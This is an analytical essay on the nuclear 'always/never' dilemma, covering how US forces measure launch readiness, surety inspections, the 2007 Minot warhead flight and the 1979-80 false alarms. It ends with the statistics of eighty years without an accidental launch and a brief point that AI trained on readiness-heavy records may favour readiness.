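# Why military organizations see nuclear readiness failures and overlook safety failures, and what this means for AI

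## What must nuclear forces always do, and never do?

States with nuclear weapons require their forces to ensure that the weapons always work when the proper authority orders their use and never go off without such an order. When a missile crew misses a launch in an exercise, an evaluator records it the same day, but when a lock, a rule or an alert sergeant prevents an accident, usually nobody records anything, because nothing happened. One could therefore argue that military organizations look after readiness better than safety, because they can see readiness failures but mostly can't see safety failures. If the same organizations buy, test and train artificial intelligence (AI) systems for nuclear work, those systems may also favor readiness over safety.

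### Positive and negative control

American specialists talk of an "always/never rule", and Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, defines the terms that go with it. Positive control is the assurance that nuclear weapons will work when a valid order arrives, and negative control is the assurance that nobody will use them without one. "Positive control" here means only that weapons work when ordered, though in ordinary speech it can mean firm control in every respect, including locks. The US military calls the combined safety, security and control of its nuclear weapons "nuclear surety".

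A readiness failure happens when a weapon, a crew or a communication link does not do what a valid order requires, as when a missile stays in its silo or a message never reaches a submarine. A safety failure happens when an accident or an unauthorized act leads to the use of a weapon without a valid order, or brings such use closer. The second part of this definition is needed because most safety failures in the historical record are near misses, in which some safeguards failed but disaster did not follow.

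People often confuse three ways in which a nuclear weapon might go off when it shouldn't. Accidental use involves no decision, as when a bomber crashes and the fire sets off the warhead on board. Unauthorized use results from a decision by someone with no right to make it, such as an officer who launches a missile without the president's order. Mistaken use occurs when someone with the authority to order a strike does so because of false information. In 1979 a training tape at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that watches for attack, produced a false warning of a Soviet strike, and US nuclear forces went to a higher state of alert, as Hays recounts. If the president had believed the warning and ordered retaliation, that would have been mistaken use.

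Neither requirement rules out mistaken use. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) states the "never" half as a ban on any launch or detonation that is accidental or lacks presidential authority. Retaliation against an attack that never happened would break neither part of that ban if the president ordered it and the crews obeyed. So a force could have perfect positive and negative control and still start a nuclear war because a tape was mistaken for a real attack. The fault would lie with the warning system, which can report an attack that is not happening (a false alarm) or fail to report a real one (a missed attack). With any given set of sensors, a setting that catches more real attacks will generally also raise more false alarms.

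### Why the two requirements conflict

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the problem its usual name, the "always/never dilemma". Scott Sagan, who studies how organizations handle nuclear weapons, credits him with it in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), in a passage that Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. According to Sagan, political authorities during the Cold War demanded that the military, for the sake of deterrence, be able and willing to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at any time and at a moment's notice, whether the United States was striking first or had already absorbed a catastrophic attack. The military was also never to have a serious weapon accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorized use. Sagan concludes that the politicians had asked for the impossible. He does not blame incompetence for the problems he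 found. He thinks the military did worse than people knew at the time, but better than anyone should reasonably have expected.

It is impossible to guarantee both that a valid order will always work and that an invalid one never will. Every lock or check between an order and a weapon can stop a valid order, and every shortcut for valid orders gives invalid ones another route. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an order must pass ten checks in a row, and each check lets a genuine order through 99 times out of 100. The probability that a genuine order passes all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, so roughly one genuine order in ten fails. Cutting the checks to three lowers the failure rate to about 3 percent, but a forged order then has to get past only three checks instead of ten.

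Spare routes have the opposite effect. If each of three radio links delivers a message nine times in ten, all three fail together only once in a thousand tries, which is very good for positive control. But a spurious order needs only one link to let it through. If each link has a one-in-a-million chance per year of passing such an order, the chance across three links is about three in a million. A few hundred test messages would give a decent estimate of the nine-in-ten delivery rate, but someone would have to watch a link for a million years to expect to see it pass a spurious order even once.

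All these calculations assume that the checks and links fail independently, which makes the results too optimistic. Sagan argued in a conference abstract, *Limits of safety* (1995), that in organizations this complex, redundant safety devices often produce hidden common-mode failures, where a single fault defeats several safeguards at once. An extra lock can therefore reduce a force's readiness by the full amount expected while adding less safety than its designers promised.

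Real safeguards show the same conflict. The two-person rule, which requires two authorized operators to act on an order, prevents a lone madman from using a weapon, but it would also prevent a lone survivor from carrying out a valid order. Permissive action links are electronic locks that keep most US weapons from arming until the crew enters the right code. Hays notes that their designers meant them to slow things down, so that people would have a last chance to notice a mistake. But a crew with a valid order and no code cannot arm its weapon.

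The most instructive case is pre-delegation, which strongly favours "always". A president tells certain commanders in advance when they may fire without a further order. *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* traces the practice to the Eisenhower administration and reports that up to seven senior commanders held this authority from then until the Ford administration. Pre-delegation means the country can still retaliate if an enemy kills the president or cuts the communication links, and it costs almost nothing compared with hardening every link against every possible attack.

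But pre-delegation only helps if it works when Washington can't be reached, so it can't depend on a lock that needs a code from Washington. The commander must hold everything needed to give a legitimate launch order, which, as Feaver and Geers point out, means he can also make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone below him. Only his integrity prevents him from doing so. Feaver and Geers add civilian control as a third demand alongside "always" and "never", and conclude that pre-delegation serves "always" at the expense of the other two. General Curtis LeMay, who headed Strategic Air Command (the bomber force, and later the land-based missiles), told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Soviets massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them on the ground. He believed he had the authority to do so. The public does not know whether any pre-delegation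 survives in the United States today.

The two requirements don't always conflict. A better sensor gives fewer false alarms and misses fewer attacks, and a message format that is hard to forge lets a crew act faster on a real order. States can also change the balance over time. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* raises the possibility that some states will alter their command arrangements as a crisis unfolds, because they can't accept a force that fails when they need it most. These states would have tight negative control in peacetime, when they need it least, and would loosen it when people are frightened and in a hurry.

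### From warning to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the collective name for the sensors, people, procedures and links that carry warnings up and orders down. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Official lists divide their work into five functions, with slightly different wording from one document to the next. For a launch in response to an attack, the American sequence goes roughly like this:

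1. Warning. Satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and radars on the ground then track the missile in flight. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* calls for two independent sources that rest on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. The assessment of whether an attack on North America is under way combines the sensor data with the judgment of NORAD's commander.
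2. Planning. Most of this happens long before any crisis. US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, keeps a library of prepared strike options and can adapt them to events.
3. Conferencing. Officers assess the warning over secure lines, and if it firms up they bring the president and his senior advisers into a further conference. (The 1979 alarm never got past the assessment stage.) In a separate brief on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service gives a flight time of around 30 minutes for a missile from Russia and perhaps half that for one from a submarine near the US coast. Some analysts reckon that a president who wanted to launch before the warheads landed would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide.
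4. Order. The president alone decides, and needs nobody's agreement. He identifies himself with codes from a card that he carries, and the Pentagon's command center and Strategic Command turn his decision into an Emergency Action Message, the coded message that carries a nuclear order to the crews.
5. Execution. The message goes out by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio that reaches submarines under water. Crews check it against sealed codes that they already hold, and two people act on it together. Bombers can still turn back after that. Missiles can't.

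The command system's work continues after the first launch. Harvey, who also writes on nuclear command for the Nautilus Institute, says its tasks include lasting control of whatever forces survive, and he wants both positive and negative control to hold throughout a crisis.

AI might be used at several of these points. Hays discusses software that merges sensor data for warning, supports decisions during the conferences, and looks for anomalies in the authentication of orders and the status of weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, US policy since 2022 has been to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or executing the president's decision, and Congress added in the defense act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards.

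### Three claims in one

The suspicion that nuclear forces favour readiness bundles together three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One explanation is that readiness failures are visible while most safety failures are not. As Feaver and Geers remark, the US military has prepared for nuclear war ever since Hiroshima and Nagasaki and has never fought one, so a successful exercise is a proxy for an outcome that nobody can observe directly. Both requirements concern events that have not happened, but crews can rehearse a launch repeatedly and count how often they get it right. They have no comparable way to rehearse an accident not happening. The Department of Defense has turned its requirements that NC3 be "assured, reliable, and resilient" into measurable criteria for exercises and tests, and those adjectives describe "always" more than "never". The same chapter places weapon safety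 and security in a separate part of the command system, so the adjectives don't show that the "never" is neglected. Near misses complicate the explanation further, because some safety failures do leave records, as the 1979 tape incident did.

I would not take for granted the next claim, that organizations respond to what they can see and neglect the rest. The locks and two-person rules are a good reason for doubt, because they cost money and reduced readiness, with no count of prevented accidents to justify them. After the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, according to Hays, the Pentagon issued guidance on checking warnings against two independent kinds of sensor. Congress later ordered an independent review of the risk of unauthorized or inadvertent use, in the defense act for fiscal year 2022. An organization that knows a single accident could be unforgivable may take more care to prevent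 one because it can't measure the danger. Evidence for the claim would have to come from decisions where the two requirements really competed and readiness won only because its failures were easier to count.

The claim about AI depends on the other two, though not completely. Developers train a system on examples, and buyers accept it based on tests. If the records contain many missed launches and very few unauthorized ones, both the examples and the tests will tend to favour readiness. That could happen even in an organization that cares a great deal about safety, because its engineers used the data they had. Engineers could avoid this by simulating accidents that haven't happened, or by enforcing the "never" requirement with fixed rules and physical locks, which don't depend on training examples.

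## How do armed forces measure whether nuclear weapons would launch?

The United States tests its nuclear forces every year and turns the results into probabilities for its war planners. U.S. Strategic Command sets the rules for this in *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting* (SI 526-01, June 2020). The Nautilus Institute obtained a censored copy under the Freedom of Information Act and put it online in 2025. Peter Hayes, the institute's director, argues in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) that the figures may give commanders, and especially the president, false confidence that a nuclear strike would go as planned.

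Most of the document is still secret. The public can read the definitions and formulas but not the numbers used in them. Strategic Command blacked out how many tests each weapon needs, how much statistical confidence the results must have, how large a decline should cause concern, and how well any weapon or crew scores. It also withheld some unclassified passages, reasoning that a reader could piece secrets together from them.

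### The damage formula

For each target, planners want to know the probability that a strike will do the damage they intend. Strategic Command calls this damage expectancy and calculates it in two steps:

damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

probability of arrival = pre-launch survivability × weapon system reliability × probability to penetrate × (1 − probability of clipping terrain)

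The terms mean the following:

- Pre-launch survivability is the chance that the weapon still exists when its turn comes, after whatever the enemy has done to it on the ground or at sea.
- Weapon system reliability is the chance that the warhead detonates at or over its aim point, leaving aside anything the enemy does. A dud engine, a guidance fault and a failed fuze all count against it.
- Probability to penetrate is the chance of getting past the enemy's defenses.
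- The released text doesn't define the probability of clipping terrain. Hayes takes it to be the chance that the weapon hits the ground on the way, which would matter most for cruise missiles that fly low. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance of a clear path.
- Probability of damage depends on the warhead's yield, the height at which it explodes, the size and hardness of the target, the distance between target and aim point, and the weapon's accuracy. The measure of accuracy is the radius within which half the warheads should arrive.

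In an invented example, a warhead has a survivability of 0.90, a reliability of 0.90, a 0.95 chance of penetrating and a 0.99 chance of clearing the terrain. Its probability of arrival is then about 0.76. If a warhead that arrives does the intended damage nine times in ten, damage expectancy is about 0.69. A planner who finds that too low can aim a second warhead at the same target. If the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one does the intended damage is about 0.90.

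Tests measure only reliability and accuracy. Survivability and penetration depend on what an enemy would do, so planners have to estimate them in other ways.

### The crews' separate score

A working missile will stay in its silo if the crew never receives the launch message or can't complete the procedure in time. Strategic Command also measures this, under the name "command and control procedures reliability", which Hayes quotes it as defining as the probability that crews will receive a valid Emergency Action Message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon when directed. The timed period runs from the message's transmission to the weapon's launch. During it, the crew has to receive the message, decode it, check that it is valid and authentic, and open any permissive action link.

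Each service chooses how to calculate this crew figure, subject to Strategic Command's approval, and the choice can change the result a lot. If crews pass all twenty exercises a year for four years and then only fourteen of twenty in the fifth, a cumulative average gives 94 percent, a moving average over the last two years gives 85 percent, and the last year alone gives 70 percent. A planner comparing an Air Force figure with a Navy figure might therefore be comparing averages calculated in different ways.

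The crew figure doesn't enter the damage formula at all. Hayes shows the effect with an example. If a missile has a reliability of 0.90 and its crew has a 0.85 chance of receiving a valid order and acting on it, the chance that both go right is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. The formula would still use 0.90. (These numbers are his own illustration, since the real ones are secret.)

The passages Hayes quotes give only one reason for leaving out the crew figure, which is that it is meant "to identify deficiencies and/or trends", or to help the services find and fix problems. He suspects that Strategic Command is still working out how to include command and control in its planning figures. There may also be a good technical reason. The formula deals with one weapon at a time, and a second warhead makes up for a weak first one only if the two fail independently. Lost orders aren't independent failures,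 because many crews listen for the same message. Suppose that the order reaches every crew 85 percent of the time and no crew the other 15 percent. With the invented numbers above, two warheads would then succeed 0.85 × 0.90, or about 77 percent, of the time. Multiplying each warhead's own figure by 0.85, as if the crews failed separately, would give 83 percent, which is too high. Hayes is right that the omission makes the plans look better than they are, but the simple multiplication in his example would correct the figure only for a single weapon.

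With or without the crew figure, the probability of arrival assumes, as Hayes points out, that somebody issued the order properly and that the crew authenticated it. A missile launched on a forged order would have the same probability of arrival as one launched on the president's order, because its engines and guidance would work just as well.

### Where the numbers come from

Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023), which follows SI 526-01, sets out the detailed test rules for land-based missiles. The most realistic test is a flight. Headquarters picks a deployed Minuteman III at least 210 days before the launch. The missile's home base checks it in its silo, and may not do any maintenance to help it pass. Technicians then take the missile apart, ship it to Vandenberg in California and reassemble it, and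 a crew from the home base launches it. Strategic Command wants every flight test to begin with an exercise Emergency Action Message where feasible, so that one test covers everything from the message to the impact. The first flight of each fiscal year uses the Airborne Launch Control System, in which a crew aboard a Navy E-6B aircraft backs up the launch crews underground.

The Air Force typically holds two simulated launches a year, at two different operational bases, and tests twelve silos and four launch control centers in all. Technicians electrically isolate the test silos from the rest of the squadron, replace the real codes with test codes and put safety pins in the missiles. Crews then go through the launch steps up to the signal that would ignite the first stage. The airborne crew normally simulates launching half the missiles on the first day, and ground crews do the rest on the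 second. Some silos may have to run on emergency power during the test.

The cheaper checks happen much more often. Every month, each missile squadron sends its missiles commands and queries and records their responses. At least twice a month at each base, an aircraft sends a radio test to every silo and tries to reach every launch control center by voice. SI 526-01 grades each base's radio link by how much of this traffic got through over the previous twelve months. A link that works 99 percent of the time is green, and one below 96 percent is red, with yellow and orange in between. Hayes finds nothing in the instruction about how a poor grade should affect the crew figure for that base. He also notes that the grades measure only whether the link is available, not whether the data would stay intact under a cyberattack.

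The Air Force has rules for what counts as a failure. If a missile part breaks during the countdown to a test flight, it scores a countdown failure, even if technicians repair the part and the missile later flies perfectly. If the broken part is special test equipment, the Air Force ignores it, because a missile launched in war wouldn't carry any. These rules seem fair, but others make the results look better. When a certain radio unit fails in a simulated launch, the Air Force still scores the launch "successful with anomaly". Silos that are already off alert are left out of the monthly checks. A base also learns about six months ahead that it will host a simulated launch, and its crews rehearse the events on a trainer. The scores therefore come from well-prepared crews and missiles that were mostly working already.

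The results go into three databases, one each for ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and gravity bombs. Each database typically lists every result by date, with the reasons for failures and for excluding any data. The record has to be detailed enough for someone else to recalculate the planning figures.

### General Hyten's 27 months

A commander can also judge readiness from how the system behaves day to day. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, did so in testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee in early 2019 (U.S. Strategic Command, 2019). He said he had not once lost connectivity with the nuclear force in his two years and three months in the job, and he took this as a sign that the system was resilient and reliable. He then told the senators, "I really can't effectively explain that to you", because people had built it fifty years earlier along many different pathways.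 According to Space Daily's *Stratcom commander Nuclear triad updates essential for defense*, he was answering a question about cyberthreats and thought the system's age protected it from them.

Hyten had gone further a few weeks before. Hayes reports that he told a conference in January 2019 that he was confident the system worked but didn't understand how or why. Hayes sees a similar view in a 2023 remark by General Kevin Chilton, who ran Strategic Command until 2011. But Chilton said only that he lacked the current information to judge the network, which is unsurprising twelve years after he left the job.

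Hyten's record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the system lost touch with its forces at random about once a year, a run of 27 months without an outage would happen about one time in ten. All 27 months were in peacetime, when the antennas were not under attack. And a commander who doesn't know why a system works will have trouble predicting which changes would break it. That is a serious problem if he plans to replace the system within about ten years, as Hyten did.

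### What about an order that isn't valid?

The crew figure is the chance that crews obey a valid order. Neither the passages of SI 526-01 that Hayes quotes nor the Air Force's chapters on launch tests give a matching figure for negative control, which would be the chance that crews obey an invalid order.

If every message in a test is valid, a crew that accepts every message will get a perfect score. An evaluator would probably notice if the crew skipped authentication, which is a required step. But a crew that appeared to authenticate the messages without really comparing the codes would pass, and would probably finish sooner than a careful crew.

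Testing whether crews reject invalid orders wouldn't be hard. An instructor could slip messages with wrong codes into a simulator session, and the services may well do this and keep the results secret. Such tests could catch a careless crew, but they have the same limit as tests of a radio link for spurious orders. Even if crews rejected 300 bad messages in a row, a statistician could say with 95 percent confidence only that they accept fewer than about one in a hundred.

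The Air Force also scores simulated launches by whether a fault would prevent launch. A fault that would is a "failure", and one that wouldn't leaves the test "successful with anomaly". This scheme has no obvious place for a fault that makes a missile too easy to launch. The checks before a simulated launch include an "inhibit test", whose name suggests a check on the command that blocks a launch, but the failure category for those checks is also a fault that would prevent launch. Accidents and safety incidents go through a separate reporting system, and Air Force Global Strike Command says explicitly that investigating a failed test doesn't replace it.

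The rules against accidental and unauthorized launch also appear in a Department of Defense manual (2014), which sets four standards for nuclear surety. The first is to prevent a weapon in an accident from producing a nuclear explosion. The second is to prevent anyone from deliberately arming or launching a weapon without orders from a competent authority. The third is to prevent inadvertent arming or launch in any normal or credible abnormal conditions. The fourth is to keep the weapons secure. The standards are worded as flat prohibitions, without probabilities, and the evidence on whether units meet them comes from surety inspections and incident reports.

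The separate rulebook doesn't prove neglect, and the same manual requires officials making a decision about safety, security or control to consider its effect on the other two. But the damage formula gives planners a percentage chance that the weapon will arrive, and nothing in the formula would change if the weapon became easier to launch without an order.

### Readiness is hard to see too

A successful exercise is only a proxy for readiness, and so is a radio link that works in peacetime. If the military has to judge both readiness and safety by proxies, the claim that it can see readiness but not safety may greatly overstate the difference between them.

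In a 1987 book chapter that Hayes summarizes, Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, argued that statistical testing can establish how reliable a weapon is, but not how reliable the command system would be under attack. An analyst would have to estimate which command posts and antennas would survive, how radio waves would travel through an upper atmosphere disturbed by nuclear explosions, how well each link would resist jamming, and what currents the electromagnetic pulse of an explosion would send through the equipment. Each estimate needs its own assumptions, and the range of possible answers becomes so wide that a single probability would not be useful.

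Carter also argued that connectivity changes over time. Aircraft fly in and out of range, backup batteries run down, generators run out of fuel, and satellites lose their ground stations. Some links may come back later. For example, a link might work for the first six minutes of an hour, fail for the next thirty, and then work for the rest. Its average connectivity is 50 percent, but an order sent in the fifth minute will get through and one sent in the twentieth won't, so the president would need to know when the link was working.

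Hayes concludes that the color grades suggest more precision than anybody has, and that this illusion of control could make a president more willing to act. The first point seems right, at least if anyone reads a peacetime grade as a wartime forecast. The second is speculation, since he offers no case in which such a grade influenced a decision. Hayes also goes too far in saying that the wartime system can't be tested in peacetime. Some parts of a war can be reproduced in tests. For example, the Air Force tests silos and launch control facilities against a simulated electromagnetic pulse every year. But peacetime tests can't reproduce a whole war, with everything failing at once and people improvising.

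The problem goes beyond communications. Governments want ready forces mainly to deter attack, but failures of deterrence are about as rare as accidental launches, so there are no events of either kind to count. Nobody knows how much deterrence a country loses if the reliability of its missiles falls from 0.90 to 0.85, or whether an adversary would notice.

Even where Carter thought statistics worked, there can be too little data. Suppose a missile's true reliability has fallen to 0.85 and the Air Force flies four of them. The probability that all four succeed is 0.85⁴, or about 52 percent. The Air Force would need 19 flights for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. But it couldn't treat any failure as an alarm, because healthy missiles with a reliability of 0.95 would also produce at least one failure in 19 flights about 62 percent of the time.

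Strategic Command's SI 526-01 requires enough tests each year to detect a specified decline with a specified level of confidence, but both figures are redacted. A service that can't run enough tests must request a waiver and estimate the smallest decline it could still detect.

Simulated launches help somewhat in detecting a decline in reliability. If the reliability of the equipment they exercise had fallen to 0.85, there would be only about a 14 percent chance that all twelve silos tested in a year would pass. But a simulated launch stops before the engine lights, so it doesn't test the flight. The Air Force gets far more results from its monthly checks, though they exercise even less of the system and least resemble a wartime launch.

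Readiness figures show the armed forces how their missiles perform in rehearsal, but they are poor evidence about how a nuclear war would go. The armed forces can order a launch drill whenever they like, pass or fail each silo, and compare this year's results with last year's. When a missile responds oddly in a monthly check, the base reports the result within three working days, and engineers work out whether the fault would have stopped a launch. The engineers then know which silo to repair, though they may have no idea whether the missile would survive the first hour of a war.

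## What evidence do accidental and unauthorized use leave behind?

As far as the public knows, there has never been an accidental nuclear explosion or an unauthorized nuclear launch. But safety failures still leave evidence. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a 2015 fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, describes accidents in which the ordinary explosives around a bomb's plutonium went off and contaminated the area. Near misses like these are much more common than disasters. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, counts thirteen well-documented close calls and presumes that there were many more. Inspectors also find broken rules at bases where nothing has gone wrong yet, and engineers calculate the chance of an accident from tests of a weapon's parts.

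There are four kinds of evidence: disasters, near misses, broken rules and engineering estimates. No disasters have occurred, and the other three kinds are indirect.

Bennett includes false alarms among his close calls. Strictly speaking, a false alarm could lead only to mistaken use, rather than accidental or unauthorized use, because the president would have ordered the strike. But the US government has published more about its false alarms of 1979 and 1980 than about most other near misses, so they are a good test of what a record of near misses can contain.

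### Surety inspections

An American unit that handles nuclear weapons must be certified and must pass a nuclear surety inspection about every 18 months. The highest possible grade is "satisfactory". In May 2008 more than 140 inspectors spent nearly ten days with the bomber wing at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Nuclear Surety Inspection conducted at Minot* (2008). The wrong tire pressure on a transport vehicle can be enough to fail a whole unit, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *No Meltdown* reported.

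Inspections therefore produce pass rates for safety too. In 2003, half of the Air Force units responsible for nuclear weapons failed their surety inspections, even though they had advance notice. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that the pass rate had never been lower.

Inspectors can catch a weakness before it does harm. The Minot wing failed an inspection in May 2008 over security and logistics, and its guards reportedly did badly in mock attacks. But a failing grade doesn't measure how likely an accident is, because a unit can fail over a soft tire as well as over a guard who lets intruders reach a warhead. No accepted formula converts the share of failed units into a probability of accidental or unauthorized use. People may also behave differently once the inspectors leave.

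The grade reflects readiness as well as negative control, the prevention of accidental and unauthorized use. The U.S. Air Force describes the inspection as an evaluation of a unit's "readiness to execute nuclear operations", so a bad result may reflect a problem with either.

### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

In August 2007 airmen at Minot loaded a B-52 with cruise missiles for a ferry flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The missiles were supposed to be inert, but six carried live nuclear warheads. The bomber sat on the tarmac overnight without a nuclear guard, flew 1,500 miles, and sat at Barksdale for another nine hours before a maintenance crew noticed the warheads. By then the warheads had been missing for 36 hours without anyone in the Air Force knowing.

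Four groups should have checked the missiles before takeoff, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* describes how those checks failed. In the last check, an officer from the bomber's crew was supposed to look at the missiles under both wings but looked at only one set, which happened to be the inert one.

Four checks give very strong protection if they fail independently, but with mistakes of this kind they probably don't. Someone who expects three other groups to check has less reason to check carefully, and if skipping a check has become normal in one group, it may have become normal in the next.

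The wing's previous defense surety inspection was in June 2006. The Air Force's account doesn't give the grade, but the inspectors' findings had not stopped the wing from handling nuclear weapons. It was still certified at the time of the flight, since Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Under the Microscope* reports that it lost its certification over the incident and regained it only in March 2008.

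The Air Force classed the flight as a "Bent Spear", one of its code names for nuclear weapon incidents. Its investigators called it an "isolated incident" and blamed an erosion of standards at both bases, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Those descriptions don't fit together very well, since a problem at two bases is hardly isolated. The Defense Science Board (2007), a panel that advises the Pentagon, looked for systemic causes and made 16 recommendations. Retired general Larry Welch, who led the study, told senators that the scope of the inspections had become "too thin" and that they no longer really demonstrated operational readiness, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. Even after a safety failure, he described the inspections' shortcomings in terms of readiness.

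An incident can be reported only if somebody notices it. The crew at Barksdale noticed the warheads because it followed the unloading procedure. If someone at Minot had spotted them before takeoff and quietly swapped the missiles, the same carelessness might have left no report.

Officials may also record only one aspect of an incident that was both a readiness failure and a loss of negative control. In October 2010 a launch control center in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear-armed missiles for nearly an hour because of a badly installed circuit card. Much of the discussion was about whether this had made the country less ready to launch. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, Bruce Blair, an analyst and former missile launch officer, was more worried that the underground centers couldn't have detected or cancelled an unauthorized launch during that hour.

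### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

When US warning sensors picked up something odd, officers at four command posts discussed it in a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a review by two senators, counted the conferences over 18 months:

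| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

All but 147 of the missile display conferences were routine. Infrared satellites detect many natural events that resemble a missile's hot exhaust, and operators also called a conference when they moved or adjusted the sensors. One of the four threat assessments concerned a real launch during a Soviet training exercise, in which one missile briefly seemed to be heading for the United States. In another, a falling piece of rocket showed up on radar as a missile from a submarine.

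The third was the alarm of 9 November 1979, when screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet attack. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president. After about six minutes no satellite had confirmed the attack, and officials decided they didn't need to act at once.

NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's publication of declassified records on the incident, calls the usual account, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. A review board that worked like an aircraft accident inquiry spent four months on the case, according to NORAD (1980), but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. NORAD responded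 by setting up a software testing site separate from the live system.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed an attack by land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles too. Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had concluded that the data was false because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks.

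A faulty computer chip worth 46 cents caused the false warning. NORAD constantly tested its lines by sending the other posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD's staff couldn't see this because they had no display of what their own computers were sending.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, lists three false alerts within two weeks. The first, on 28 May, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. After a longer one on 3 June, programmers added a check meant to recognize the error if it recurred. When it did recur on 6 June, the check didn't identify it immediately, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

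Even this well-studied record has gaps and contradictions. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, counts the false warning on 6 June as a fifth threat assessment conference. The senators' count of four is probably right, because the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same day as the warning, says officers kept the response below that level.

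A more serious gap in the evidence concerns faults in the equipment itself. NORAD had precise counts of the thousands of routine conferences, which all came from sensors that had detected something or that operators were adjusting. But before June 1980 it kept no record of false data produced by its own computers and communications gear, the kind of fault that sent the bomber crews running. Its spokesmen could only guess, telling Hart and Goldwater that such faults might occur two or three times a year.

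### Why warning systems reverse the pattern

For launch crews, readiness failures are easy to produce in drills, while accidental and unauthorized launches are almost impossible to observe. For warning systems, safety failures are easier to observe, because false alarms happen all the time and officers log them. The readiness failure would be missing a real nuclear missile attack, and there is no data on that because no such attack has ever happened.

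Operators can still check some of a sensor's functions in peacetime. Other countries test real missiles, and if a radar tracks one that a satellite failed to detect, the operators learn of the failure. But a missile test, like a launch drill, can't show how the system would perform under attack, which officers can rehearse only in exercises.

If NORAD cared only about the errors it could count, it would make its sensors less and less sensitive until the false alarms stopped. Its log would show fewer errors every year, and nobody would discover the harm until the system missed an attack. Hart and Goldwater describe the balance between missing a launch and swamping the system with irrelevant data as a continuing problem. They also asked whether the officers who handled the June alarms so well could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come just before it. Although Congress had ordered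 their report because of false alarms, the senators also considered a missed attack, which had never happened.

### What eighty years without an accident can prove

Suppose the chance of an accidental nuclear launch is the same every year, and call it p. The chance of n years without one is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set the 95 percent upper bound on p at the value that would give such a record only a 5 percent chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

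Eighty years without an accidental launch give an upper bound of 3/80, or 3.75 percent a year, on the rate of accidental launches. If the true rate were that high and stayed there, the chance of at least one accidental launch in the next fifty years would be 1 − 0.9625⁵⁰, or about 85 percent.

The 4 percent figure is only an upper bound, so it doesn't mean that an accident is likely. A rate of one in a million a year would also almost certainly produce eighty years without an accident. The record makes rates well above 4 percent implausible but does little to distinguish among lower ones. To show in the same way that the rate is below 0.1 percent a year, a country would need about 3,000 years without an accident.

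Counting missile-years instead of years does not lower the upper bound on a country's risk of an accidental launch. A force of 400 missiles that has gone 60 years without an accidental launch has accumulated 24,000 missile-years, so the bound for one missile is 3/24,000, or about one in 8,000 a year. But the country owns all 400 missiles, and 400 × 1/8,000 is 5 percent a year, the same as 3/60. The extra missiles make the sample 400 times larger, but they also give the force 400 times as many chances to have an accident.

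A best guess for p also requires an assumption about how likely each value was before looking at the record. One standard method treats every possible value as equally likely and then updates on the record. After n years without an event, the average value of p is 1/(n + 2), which for 80 years is about 1.2 percent. Another standard starting assumption, which puts more weight on very low and very high rates, leads to about 0.6 percent, half as much from the same record.

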